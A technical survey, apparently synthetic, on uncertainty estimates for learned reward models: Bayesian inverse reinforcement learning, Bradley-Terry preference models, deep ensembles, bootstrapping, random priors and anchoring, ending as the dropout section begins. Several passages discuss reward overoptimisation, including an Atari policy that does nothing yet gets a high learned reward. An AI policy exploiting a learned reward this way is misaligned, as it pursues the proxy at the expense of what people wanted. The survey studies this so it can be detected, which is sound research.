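# Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations as estimates of uncertainty about a learned reward

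## What uncertainty about a learned reward means

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by giving it a number, the reward, for each situation it reaches. The machine then searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game, but for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer who tried to define a reward for either task from a robot's sensor readings would probably end up with a rough proxy, and a robot that optimised it might well do something nobody wanted.

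Reward learning infers a reward from data that people provide. The result is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to score states, courses of action or texts by how much a person values them. The data come in three main forms. Demonstrations are recordings of someone doing the task, and inferring a reward from them is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ranked demonstrations are also ordered from worst to best, so even poor attempts are informative. With pairwise preferences, a judge picks the better of two options, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a language model, so people don't have to perform the task themselves.

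### Many rewards fit the same data

None of these data single out one reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) began by characterising the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) points out that infinitely many rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states, in which the demonstrator's preferred action in state s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A large reward at any one of these three states would explain the demonstrator's choices.

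*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of nine squares in which the demonstrator walks from one corner to an exit worth 10 points, avoiding a square worth −30. After fifty steps of demonstration, the sign of the exit's reward was still uncertain. The demonstrator might be heading for the exit because its reward is positive, or might be leaving because the other squares are unpleasant. The exit's reward could be negative only if other squares had negative rewards too, so the uncertainty was about the combination of rewards, not each square separately.

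On that grid both explanations produce the same route. With a second exit near the start they would part ways, since someone who only wants to leave takes the nearer exit and someone who wants the prize walks on. Reward ambiguity means differences of this kind, between reward functions that fit the data about equally well and that would change which behaviour is best. (Some rewards differ on paper without ever changing behaviour, and those differences are harmless.)

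How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) distinguish, in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, between the ambiguity that would survive any number of demonstrations and the further uncertainty that comes from having only a few. A different kind of evidence can sometimes remove ambiguity that more demonstrations cannot. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal, because no other behaviour would earn more. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules that reward out.

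### Two models of how people produce data

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, the probabilities one would assign before seeing any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest, for example, a prior that favours rewards near zero when most states should matter little, and one with peaks at the low and high ends when a task has a few goal states. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data $D$:

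$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The left-hand side is the reward posterior, the probability of each reward function $R$ given the prior and the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that the person would have produced these data if $R$ were the true reward. It requires a model of how people turn what they value into actions or judgements.

For demonstrations the standard model is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator usually takes good actions and sometimes slips:

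$$P(D \mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the action the demonstrator took in state $s$, and the sum is over all actions $b$ available in $s$. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the optimal Q-value, which is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then acting optimally under $R$, with later rewards counting for less. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. When choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 5.

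For preferences the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers trajectory $\tau_j$ (a sequence of states) to trajectory $\tau_i$ as

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the predicted return, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Only the difference between the two returns matters, and the probability is the logistic function of that difference. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Ranked demonstrations fit the same formula once one breaks the ranking into pairs. For language models the reward model scores a whole answer at once, and the score takes the place of the return.

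### Why exact sampling is expensive

The two formulas look alike, but the first contains optimal Q-values and the second contains only sums of predicted rewards. This difference is the main factor in how much computation a posterior requires.

The posterior has an exact formula only in special cases, so researchers sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler proposes a slightly different reward, multiplies its prior by its likelihood, and accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing the product with that of the current reward. If it runs for long enough, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. But the Boltzmann likelihood requires the optimal Q-values for every proposed reward, and computing them means finding the best behaviour in every state under that reward. Ramachandran and Amir called this "an expensive operation", and their sampler, PolicyWalk,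 reduces the work by starting from the best policy for the previous reward and correcting it where necessary.

That shortcut is adequate only for very small problems. In the 2024 timings by Bajgar and colleagues, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds per effective sample (a count that allows for the similarity of successive samples) with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36, and 246 seconds with 144. Their own sampler, ValueWalk, reverses the calculation by proposing Q-values and deriving the reward from them. This is easy because the immediate reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what comes next. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample. It still took 2 to 19 hours on three classic control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

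When the state is a video-game image, finding the best behaviour means training a policy by reinforcement learning. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reported that drawing one posterior sample with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took more than 10 hours of policy training on a graphics processor. The paper's alternative, Bayesian REX, uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Given 66 preference labels on an Atari game, it drew 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

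The contrast combines two separate savings in computation. The change of likelihood removes the policy training, and sampling only a small part of the network reduces the work for each proposal. A reward model has an encoder, the layers that turn an input into a list of features, and a head, the final layer or layers that turn the features into a reward. Brown and colleagues trained the encoder first, froze it, and sampled only the weights of a linear head. The return of a trajectory then equals the head's weights multiplied by the trajectory's summed features, and those sums need computing only once. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, each proposal takes 768 multiplications, whereas sampling the whole network would require processing every frame of every demonstration again for each proposal.

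The five-minute figure therefore applies to sampling a posterior over the last layer's weights, given one fixed encoder. If the encoder has dropped something the judge cares about, none of the 100,000 samples can restore it. Brown and colleagues saw that an encoder trained on the rankings alone might overfit to a handful of preferences, so they also trained it on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state. This reduces the risk but doesn't measure how much remains. Sampling all the weights of a deep network is still hard under either likelihood, so people who work only with preferences also look for substitutes.

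Learning from preferences instead of demonstrations can also give worse results. In small gridworlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning clearly beat Bayesian REX, which had to create preferences by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues learns a reward from demonstrations by fitting a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over Q-values and deriving the reward from it. It learned from raw pixels in two Atari games, a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation against MCMC samples in 64-square gridworlds but had no sampled posterior to check it against in Atari.

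### What the substitutes are supposed to measure

A surrogate posterior is an easily computed set or distribution of reward functions used in place of the exact reward posterior. The common ones are ensembles (several networks trained on the same task), Monte Carlo dropout (one network with random units switched off at each prediction) and a Laplace approximation on the last layer (a Gaussian around that layer's trained weights). Each gives many predictions for the same input, and the spread is their variance or standard deviation.

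The spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels themselves. Judges misclick, disagree with one another and sometimes face two options of nearly equal merit. Christiano and colleagues included some of this randomness in their likelihood by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a steady rate even when one clip is far better than the other.

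A single predicted probability cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose ten reward models give an average probability of 50% that a judge will prefer clip A to clip B. If all ten give 50%, the judge is probably about equally likely to choose either clip, and another label would add little information. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the data so far have apparently not determined which clip the judge tends to prefer, and one more label could. The definition of epistemic uncertainty fits demonstrations a little awkwardly, since some ambiguity about the reward would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. It still makes sense to count that ambiguity as epistemic wherever other data, such as a ranking or a demonstration in a changed environment, would resolve it.

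People use the spread in several ways. One is to choose which questions to ask. If labels are expensive, it makes sense to ask about the pairs on which the reward functions disagree most. Uncertainty can also guide requests for demonstrations. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and keeps requesting demonstrations until it can bound, with high confidence, how far its policy falls short of the best one. Their bound used an MCMC posterior, and a surrogate would have to supply the same information with less computation.

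Uncertainty estimates can also be used to make a policy cautious. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for the reward models used to train language models, lists work that subtracts a multiple of the spread from the predicted reward, or discards samples with uncertain rewards. This is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which a policy raises the learned reward so far that the true reward falls.

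The spread can also flag unfamiliar behaviour. Brown and colleagues tested this in the Atari game Beam Rider with the samples from Bayesian REX. They included a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game running until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps. A learned reward that is slightly positive at every step will rate such a policy highly. The do-nothing policy's average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game, but its true score was zero. The problem showed in the lower tail, where the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the other four.

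Their results for Breakout were less clear. A policy that scored 401 had a fifth percentile of −370, while a policy that scored nothing because it never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0. This was probably because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the successful policy was doing things no demonstration had shown. After the researchers added one ranked example of each policy, the fifth percentile rose to 289 for the successful policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. In this case, a wide spread marked behaviour that the data did not cover, whether good or bad, and new data narrowed it. A reward posterior ought to behave this way, but the result comes from sampled head weights and ranked demonstrations, so it is weak evidence about the surrogates that need less computation.

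### How ensembles of reward networks came into use

Early neural reward models produced a single reward function. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) trained a network to infer rewards from demonstrations, solving the planning problem again at every training step. Their method did not indicate which other reward functions would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

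Christiano and colleagues used ensembles two years later, with preferences instead of demonstrations. Judges compared clips one or two seconds long, and by default three networks each learned from a different random resample of the comparisons. They rescaled the three outputs and averaged them to get the reward for the policy. They also used the networks' disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show the judges. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this method "a crude approximation", and in tests with simulated judges, performance on some tasks was better when they chose pairs at random.

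In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues used an ensemble in trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), their method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations. For simulated robots, they trained five networks on different random pairs of trajectory fragments, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and used the average as the policy's reward. They said they did this to prevent overfitting, and they did not use the spread among the five networks.

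Later work made the posterior interpretation explicit. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) presents ensembles and dropout as ways to approximate the reward posterior under the Bradley-Terry model, and reports that different random seeds were enough to make the networks in an ensemble diverse. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant approach to uncertainty in reward models for language models.

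An ensemble can be diverse without approximating a posterior. Its networks may disagree because the data don't determine the reward, but also because they started from different random weights, were trained on the data in a different order or stopped training too early. This training noise would be there even if the data did determine the reward. Conversely, networks that share an encoder may agree about an input whose reward the data don't determine, because they all use the same features.

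Most of the evidence on these points comes from reward models trained on preferences, and less comes from demonstrations alone, so it matters which kind of data each finding rests on. For every surrogate, the evidence needs to show whether the spread tracks ambiguity about the reward or noise from training.

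## Ensembles built from random seeds, resampled data and random priors

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed. Other methods also give each network different data or its own random prior. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a combination of the two produces exact samples from the posterior. Reward models trained on preferences don't meet these conditions, so the result is mainly useful for understanding what the different data and the random priors each contribute.

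### Training with different seeds

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described what became the standard recipe. Every network trains on the whole dataset, but starts from its own random weights and goes through the data in its own order. They recommended five networks as a default and tested the method on regression and classification. For preferences, the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge preferred $x_i^+$ to $x_i^-$ in comparison $i$, network $k$ minimises

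$$L_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{ik},\qquad \ell_{ik}=\log\left(1+e^{-[r_k(x_i^+)-r_k(x_i^-)]}\right)$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the network's reward for a clip or an answer $x$. A comparison adds little to the loss when the network scores the preferred option far above the other. After training, the $K$ networks give $K$ rewards for any $x$, and *RewardUQ* summarises them by their mean and standard deviation:

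$$\bar r(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x),\qquad u(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_k(x)-\bar r(x)\right)^2}$$

The mean serves as the reward, and $u(x)$ is the spread. If the data were demonstrations, the Boltzmann likelihood would replace this loss, and the step that takes the most compute, planning or policy training, would have to be repeated for each network.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in reward, which can distort the spread of rewards across an ensemble. If one network's rewards are all 10 points higher than another's, the two make identical predictions about every comparison, but the standard deviation of their rewards is about 7 for every response. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty on $(r_k(x_i^+)+r_k(x_i^-))^2$ to keep each network's rewards centred on zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. Measuring the spread of the difference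 between two responses' rewards also removes any constant offset between networks.

The original method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured something slightly different from $u(x)$. For regression, each network predicted both a mean and a noise variance, and the variance of the combined prediction was the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. They showed on a toy problem with 20 data points that the variance of the means alone was a poorer measure of total uncertainty. A reward ensemble uses only the variance of the means. This is reasonable if the goal is to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for randomness in the labels, but good results for the full method don't necessarily apply to $u(x)$.

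### Resampling the comparisons

The bootstrap varies the data as well as the seed. Each network gets its own random weight $c_{ik}$ for each comparison, which stays fixed throughout training:

$$L_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}$$

The classic bootstrap draws $n$ comparisons at random with replacement and sets $c_{ik}$ to the number of times comparison $i$ is drawn. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler version in which each weight is 0 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases the average weight is 1, so the expected loss is the same as without the bootstrap.

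Resampling leaves each network with fewer distinct examples to learn from. A classic bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct data points, and 0/2 weights keep 50%. With 66 preference labels, as in the Atari experiment with Bayesian REX, each network would train on about 42 or 33 distinct comparisons, respectively. Jain and Bates (2025) avoided this in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* by drawing continuous weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so that every example keeps some weight.

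Resampling also can't produce disagreement when all the data agree. If the longer answer won all 66 comparisons, it would win in every resample too, and the networks could all learn to reward length, even if the judge cared about some other quality that the longer answers happened to have. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the same objection for an agent that has never received any reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zero rewards, so a bootstrap ensemble may predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited.

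### Random priors and anchors

Osband and colleagues proposed a source of disagreement that doesn't depend on the data. Each ensemble member consists of two networks, and its prediction is their sum:

$$r_k(x)=f_k(x)+\beta\,p_k(x)$$

The prior network $p_k$ has fixed random weights, and $\beta$ sets its scale. Training updates only $f_k$, applying the same loss as before to the sum $f_k + \beta p_k$. On the training data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the members agree. Far from the data, the loss does not require $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$, so the members keep some of their original differences.

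Anchoring applies the same idea to the weights. Member $k$ has a random anchor point $\theta_k^0$ and pays a penalty for moving away from it:

$$L_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{ik}+\frac{\lambda}{d}\left\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^0\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ contains the member's $d$ weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor can be a separate random draw, but it is simpler to use the member's own initial weights, as *RewardUQ* does for preference-trained reward models. Anchoring pulls the members towards different points, whereas an ordinary weight penalty pulls them all towards zero and so makes them more alike.

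Anchoring and additive priors are equivalent for a linear model but can behave very differently in deep networks. Osband and colleagues tested both on a chain-shaped task in which an agent finds the single reward only by making the right move at every step. Among ensembles of 20 networks, only those with additive priors scaled to long chains, while anchoring had little effect. The researchers suggest that anchoring's penalty may constrain the network's output only weakly because it is spread over a huge number of weights. Their ensembles predicted the value of actions in reinforcement learning, so the results are indirect evidence about reward models.

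### The exact result for linear models

The reason for combining noisy data with random anchors comes from a short proof, given by Osband and colleagues as a check on their method. Suppose the reward is linear, $r(x)=x^\top\theta$, and people give numerical ratings $y_i=x_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i$ instead of preferences. The rating noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the posterior is Gaussian with

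$$\text{covariance }A^{-1},\quad \text{mean }A^{-1}\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2},\quad\text{where } A=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{v}$$

To create an ensemble member, add fresh noise $e$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every rating, draw an anchor $\theta^0$ from the prior, and minimise

$$\left\lVert y+e-X\theta\right\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\left\lVert\theta-\theta^0\right\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

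$$\hat\theta=A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top (y+e)}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\theta^0}{v}\right)$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so $\hat\theta$ is Gaussian too. Its mean equals the posterior mean because $e$ and $\theta^0$ both have mean zero. Inside the bracket, the noise term $X^\top e/\sigma^2$ has covariance $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the anchor term $\theta^0/v$ has covariance $I/v$. These add up to $A$, so $\hat\theta$ has covariance $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$. This is also the posterior covariance, so each member is an exact posterior sample.

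The smallest example has one weight $w$ with prior $N(0,1)$, one observation $y=1$, and noise variance 1. The posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Each ensemble member minimises $(1+e-w)^2+(w-w_0)^2$, where $e$ is noise added to the observation and $w_0$ is the member's anchor, both drawn independently from $N(0,1)$. The solution is $w=(1+e+w_0)/2$. Across members, $w$ has mean 0.5 and variance $(1+1)/4=0.5$, matching the posterior. The table shows what happens without the added noise or with every anchor fixed at the prior mean, zero. The last column adds a second, independent weight with no data about it.

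| Ensemble member | $w$ | Mean of $w$ | Variance of $w$ | Variance of the unobserved weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise and random anchor | $(1+e+w_0)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random anchor only | $(1+w_0)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Label noise only | $(1+e)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With one observation the two ingredients contribute equally, but the label noise's share grows with more data. After $n$ observations of $w$ the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, of which label noise supplies $n/(n+1)^2$ and the anchor $1/(n+1)^2$. With nine observations these are 0.09 and 0.01. An ensemble with random anchors and no label noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.1, when the correct value is about 0.32. An ensemble with label noise alone would have a standard deviation of 0.3 for $w$, which is nearly right, but zero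 for the weight that was never observed.

Making the anchors more variable doesn't fully solve the problem. Doubling their variance in the second row gives $w$ the correct variance of 0.5, but raises the variance of the unobserved weight to 2. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved more generally that if the signal-to-noise ratio differs between directions in the input space, an ensemble that has the correct mean and uses random priors without perturbing the data cannot match the posterior under any tuning. If the ratio is the same in every direction, tuning can make up for the missing noise.

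This affects the anchored reward ensembles in *RewardUQ*, whose loss uses random anchors but does not perturb the labels or their weights. The loss also averages over comparisons without dividing the anchor penalty by $n$. If every comparison appeared ten times, the loss and the ensemble's spread would therefore not change, whereas a posterior would narrow given ten times as many independent labels. The loss does not correct for this itself, though retuning $\lambda$ for each dataset could.

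The fourth row of the table also matters in practice. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that seeds alone give no spread in linear regression with a strictly convex loss, because every member reaches the same minimum. The Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary weight penalty is also strictly convex in the weights of a linear head, so if several linear heads share a frozen encoder and differ only in their seeds, any spread among them must come from stopping training early.

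### Why the proof fails for preference labels

The proof requires the best-fitting weights to be a linear function of the labels and the anchor, which is true for squared error but not for the Bradley-Terry loss. A preference label is also a choice between two options, so it has no numerical rating to add Gaussian noise to. Randomly weighting the comparisons can replace that noise, but the result is only approximate, even for a linear reward.

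Suppose the data is a single comparison between two answers that differ by 1 in their only feature, and the judge prefers the answer with more of it. The difference in reward then equals a single weight $w$, again with prior $N(0,1)$. Numerical integration gives a posterior with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. Ensemble members with random anchors alone have mean 0.41 and variance 0.68. Adding 0/2 weights changes these to 0.35 and 0.88, which brings the variance closer to the posterior's but moves the mean further away.

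The bootstrap approximation improves with more data, at least in simple models. Jain and Bates found that bootstrap estimates agreed closely with MCMC samples for logistic regression, which has the same form of likelihood as a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model. They also proved that the bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty becomes correct as the dataset grows, assuming that the true model is among the candidates and that the data would eventually identify its parameters. Both assumptions are questionable in reward learning, where the main worry is what the data fail to identify.

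### What theory says about deep networks

Deep networks differ from the fourth row of the table because their loss has many minima. The starting point can matter even in a linear model if there are more weights than observations. For example, if there are two weights and the only observation depends on the first, gradient descent without a penalty fits the first weight and leaves the second at its random starting value. Members with different seeds then have the same first weight but different second weights, so the random initialisation acts as a prior.

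Very wide networks behave in much the same way. As the width of the layers goes to infinity, a network trained by gradient descent on squared error comes to behave like a linear function of its weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the formula for the trained network in this limit:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(f_0(X)-Y\right)$$

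Here $f_0$ is the network before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. On the training data, the correction cancels $f_0$ and the network outputs exactly $Y$. Elsewhere it removes only part of $f_0$, and the remainder varies from seed to seed. In this limit, even perfectly trained networks therefore disagree about inputs whose outputs the data don't determine.

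The distribution of trained networks still isn't a Bayesian posterior. That would require the same kernel, up to a constant multiple, to describe both the initial variation between networks and the correction made by training. The initial outputs have a kernel $\mathcal K$ that corresponds to the last layer only, while the correction uses $\Theta$, which also includes contributions from all the earlier layers. Ordinary random priors don't fix this mismatch. He et al. add to each member a fixed random function that supplies exactly the missing variance, and prove that each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior under a prior with kernel $\Theta$. They also show that a standard ensemble's uncertainty is never greater than this posterior's. In a toy regression with two clusters of training points, standard ensembles were overconfident outside the clusters, while the modified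 ones matched the calculated posterior.

The correction helped in some experiments and made little difference in others. He and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower than the standard ones. There was no clear difference when they trained on photographs of objects and tested on a mixture of such photographs and house numbers. They treated classification as regression with squared error, so these results don't directly cover the Bradley-Terry loss.

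In the infinite-width limit, the variance between seeds depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Random network distillation, which needs no labels, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the remaining error as a measure of novelty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the same limit, the expected squared error is proportional to the variance of a deep ensemble. The spread of a reward ensemble in this limit therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is and contains no information about whether the labels were consistent. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the labels can have some influence because the curvature of the loss depends on the predicted probabilities.

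Variational inference gives another view of what is missing from a seeds-only ensemble. It looks for a distribution $q$ over weights that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[-\log P(D\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,P(\theta)\right)$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data $D$. The second measures how far $q$ is from the prior and prevents $q$ from collapsing onto the best-fitting weights. Training several networks separately reduces only the first term, so nothing in the objective keeps the networks apart. Their diversity depends on where they started and on how many different solutions fit the data.

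*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that most of the reasons for calling deep ensembles non-Bayesian would also disqualify nearly every popular approximation in Bayesian deep learning. On this view, a method should be judged by how closely it approximates the true Bayesian prediction, whatever its motivation. That seems the right standard for a surrogate posterior too. The infinite-width results show that seeds-only ensembles are not exact, but they don't show that dropout or a Laplace approximation comes any closer.

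### Why bootstrapping often adds little

Resampling the data for each member of a deep ensemble has often made predictions worse than varying only the random seeds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it reduced performance in their experiments. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), the ordinary bootstrap had larger errors than a seeds-only ensemble on all eight regression datasets, for example 12.5 against 10.4 on one of them. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), a bootstrap ensemble can even do worse than a single network trained on all the data.

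In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested whether bootstrapping fails to help because each network learns from fewer distinct examples. Bootstrapping still gave no benefit over simpler baselines after they adjusted for the number of unique data points, so lost data does not fully explain the result. Random seeds may already produce most of the diversity that resampling would.

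Jain and Bates trained an ensemble with different random seeds on each of several bootstrap datasets, then split the estimated epistemic uncertainty into a part due to seeds and a part due to resampling. On four classification tasks, three with images and one with news articles, the resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble, with no resampling, recovered 83% to 94% of the seed part.

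They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger component of the true Bayesian uncertainty. The measurements are informative, but this conclusion goes further than the theory supports. The proof covers models in which training finds a single best set of parameters, where the seed part would be zero. It doesn't establish whether the large seed part in real networks reflects uncertainty that the data leave unresolved or just training noise.

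Dwaracherla and colleagues defend the bootstrap, objecting that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles on problems with little label noise and judged them by predictions for one input at a time. Such tests can miss the purpose of an ensemble, which is to represent how outcomes for different inputs are related. Suppose a judge whose attitude to length is unknown makes two comparisons, each between a long answer and a short one, and the reward models give the long answer an average 50% probability of winning each time. If every model gives 50%, the chance that the long answer wins both is 25%. If half the models give 95% and half give 5%, it is about 45%. Only the second ensemble captures that the result of one comparison would help predict the other.

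In their experiments on synthetic data and photographs, different kinds of ensemble mostly performed similarly on single predictions, but random priors clearly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping usually added nothing to well-tuned priors, and 0/2 weights did badly on ordinary photographs with ten networks. Bootstrapping did help when they corrupted a quarter of the labels in some classes and left the other classes clean. Preference data may well resemble this case, since some pairs of answers are nearly tied and others are not. That would be a reason to try resampling on reward models, preferably in a form that keeps most of the comparisons, but these experiments involved neither preferences nor demonstrations.

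### Cheaper ensembles

Training five separate copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so most reward ensembles for language models share some of the computation between members. The version that needs the least compute runs one encoder with several heads, each with its own random initialisation and, optionally, its own anchor and data weights. With a frozen encoder, as in Bayesian REX, an extra head adds almost no compute, but the shared features can make the heads less diverse.

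Zanger and colleagues prove that the outputs of a network with several heads are statistically independent in the infinite-width limit, even though the heads share every hidden layer. They call this independence an artifact of the limit, in which networks don't learn new features. A practical encoder has learned its features from data, so the result doesn't show that heads sharing an encoder are independent in a real reward model.

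Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let each member change the encoder too. They leave a pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and add a trainable product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. In the LoRA ensemble tested by *RewardUQ*, each member has its own adapters and linear head, and trains with the same anchored loss as the multi-head version. Members can develop different features, but each needs its own pass through the language model, and the extra computation led the researchers to stop at models of 4 billion parameters.

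Anchoring the adapters adds little to the ensemble's random prior, which comes almost entirely from the linear heads. $B$ is usually initialised at zero, so every member starts with the same encoder and only the heads differ. Pulling each adapter towards its starting point therefore pulls all the encoders towards the same pretrained features.

Epistemic neural networks replace the fixed list of members with a random input. The reward $r_\theta(x\mid z)$ depends on an index $z$, which one draws from a fixed distribution, and each value of $z$ gives a different reward function. If $z$ is simply a number from 1 to $K$ that selects a separate network, this is an ordinary ensemble. With a continuous index, a single network can represent any number of reward functions. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained a reward model of this kind on simulated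 preferences, with a small network on top of a frozen language model. They minimised

$$L(\theta)=\lambda\left\lVert\theta-\theta^0\right\rVert+\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta,z)\right]$$

where $\ell_i(\theta,z)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $i$ for index $z$, and $\theta^0$ is the initial set of weights. Before training, drawing $z$ at random amounts to drawing a reward function from a prior, and the penalty preserves some of that variety. To find the spread for an answer, one draws many values of $z$ and takes the standard deviation of the rewards. More draws give a more precise estimate of the spread, but they can't correct it if training has made the network respond too little or too much to $z$.

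## Monte Carlo dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation

Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation both start from a single trained network. Dropout switches off units at random and measures how much the predicted reward varies. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss to calculate how far the weights could move before the fit became noticeably worse. Both methods have Bayesian derivations, but the one for dropout only loosely constrains the size of the spread. The Laplace derivation constrains it much more tightly, provided that only the weights of a linear head are treated as uncertain.

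### Dropout in a reward network

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$, and most software divides the surviving units by $1-p$ to keep the average output the same. People normally switch dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each random mask (the list of dropped units) gives a slightly different reward function. The mean reward over many masks is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the estimate of uncertainty.

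If the mask applies only to the features $z_j(x)$ that enter a linear head with weights $w_j$, the variance has an exact formula:

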